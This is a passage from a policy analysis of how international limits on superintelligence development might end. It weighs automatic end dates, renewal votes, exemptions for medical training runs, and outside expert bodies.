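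Much of the disagreement about end dates is about the ratio of H to C. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone will want near-certainty before any automatic release, while those who think the main risks are manageable will see an open-ended limit as the greater danger. The estimate of q should also account for the refusals. If the three governments have good information and still have not agreed after five years, that is some evidence that lifting the limits is not yet safe.

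### Votes, waivers and outside judges

Governments that reject both an unlimited term and an automatic end could require a vote to renew the limits. The result would depend heavily on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the same three states vote once, in the fifth year, and each has an even chance of wanting to continue. The limits survive with probability 0.125 if renewal needs all three votes, 0.5 if it needs two, and 0.875 if the limits continue unless all three vote to end them.

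Finke's main objection to a fixed term applies here too. Companies that expected the vote to fail could spend the last year buying chips and preparing large training runs, so development would jump when it resumed. Everyone who wanted the limits to end would also know when to lobby. A short term gives the waiting side more influence because votes are more frequent, but it gives safety researchers less time between them.

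Waivers could allow some restricted activity while keeping limits on the rest. Waivers for individual states, like those in Latin America's nuclear-free zone, would free some rivals and leave others bound. Exempting types of work is more promising. The book's treaty would let two thirds of the council permit large training runs for purposes such as medical technology, and every party could use the exemption. Such exemptions would also reduce C, the loss from keeping the remaining limits too long.

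Exempting medical models is difficult because a large model trained for medicine may learn to do other things, and nobody knows at what scale general capabilities become dangerous. Exemptions would also tend to go to the industries with the most influence. Once those industries were exempt, fewer people would press for an agreed way to lift the remaining limits, and countries without such industries might wait longer than they would have without exemptions.

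An outside body could make the decision if governments did not trust one another to make it honestly. The International Atomic Energy Agency did this successfully in January 2016, when it only had to check a list of physical steps in Iran. Ruling out hidden activity there was much harder. Judging whether superintelligence would be safe resembles the harder task, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

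Finke doubts that states would accept such a body's verdict. A council of experts might be more cautious than the governments, or less, or it might care more about extinction than about unemployment. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to join. Independence would be another problem, because many of the people best able to judge frontier systems have worked for the companies that build them.

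A compromise would let the body's finding take effect unless a majority of the parties rejected it within a fixed period. No single government could then block the end of the limits, but a majority could still stop a decision it thought reckless. Governments could instead dispute the choice of experts, as Russia and China did in 2026 when they rejected candidates for the panel meant to monitor sanctions on Iran. The clause would therefore need a rule for filling empty seats, because otherwise a state that wanted to keep the limits could prevent a finding by keeping the seats empty.
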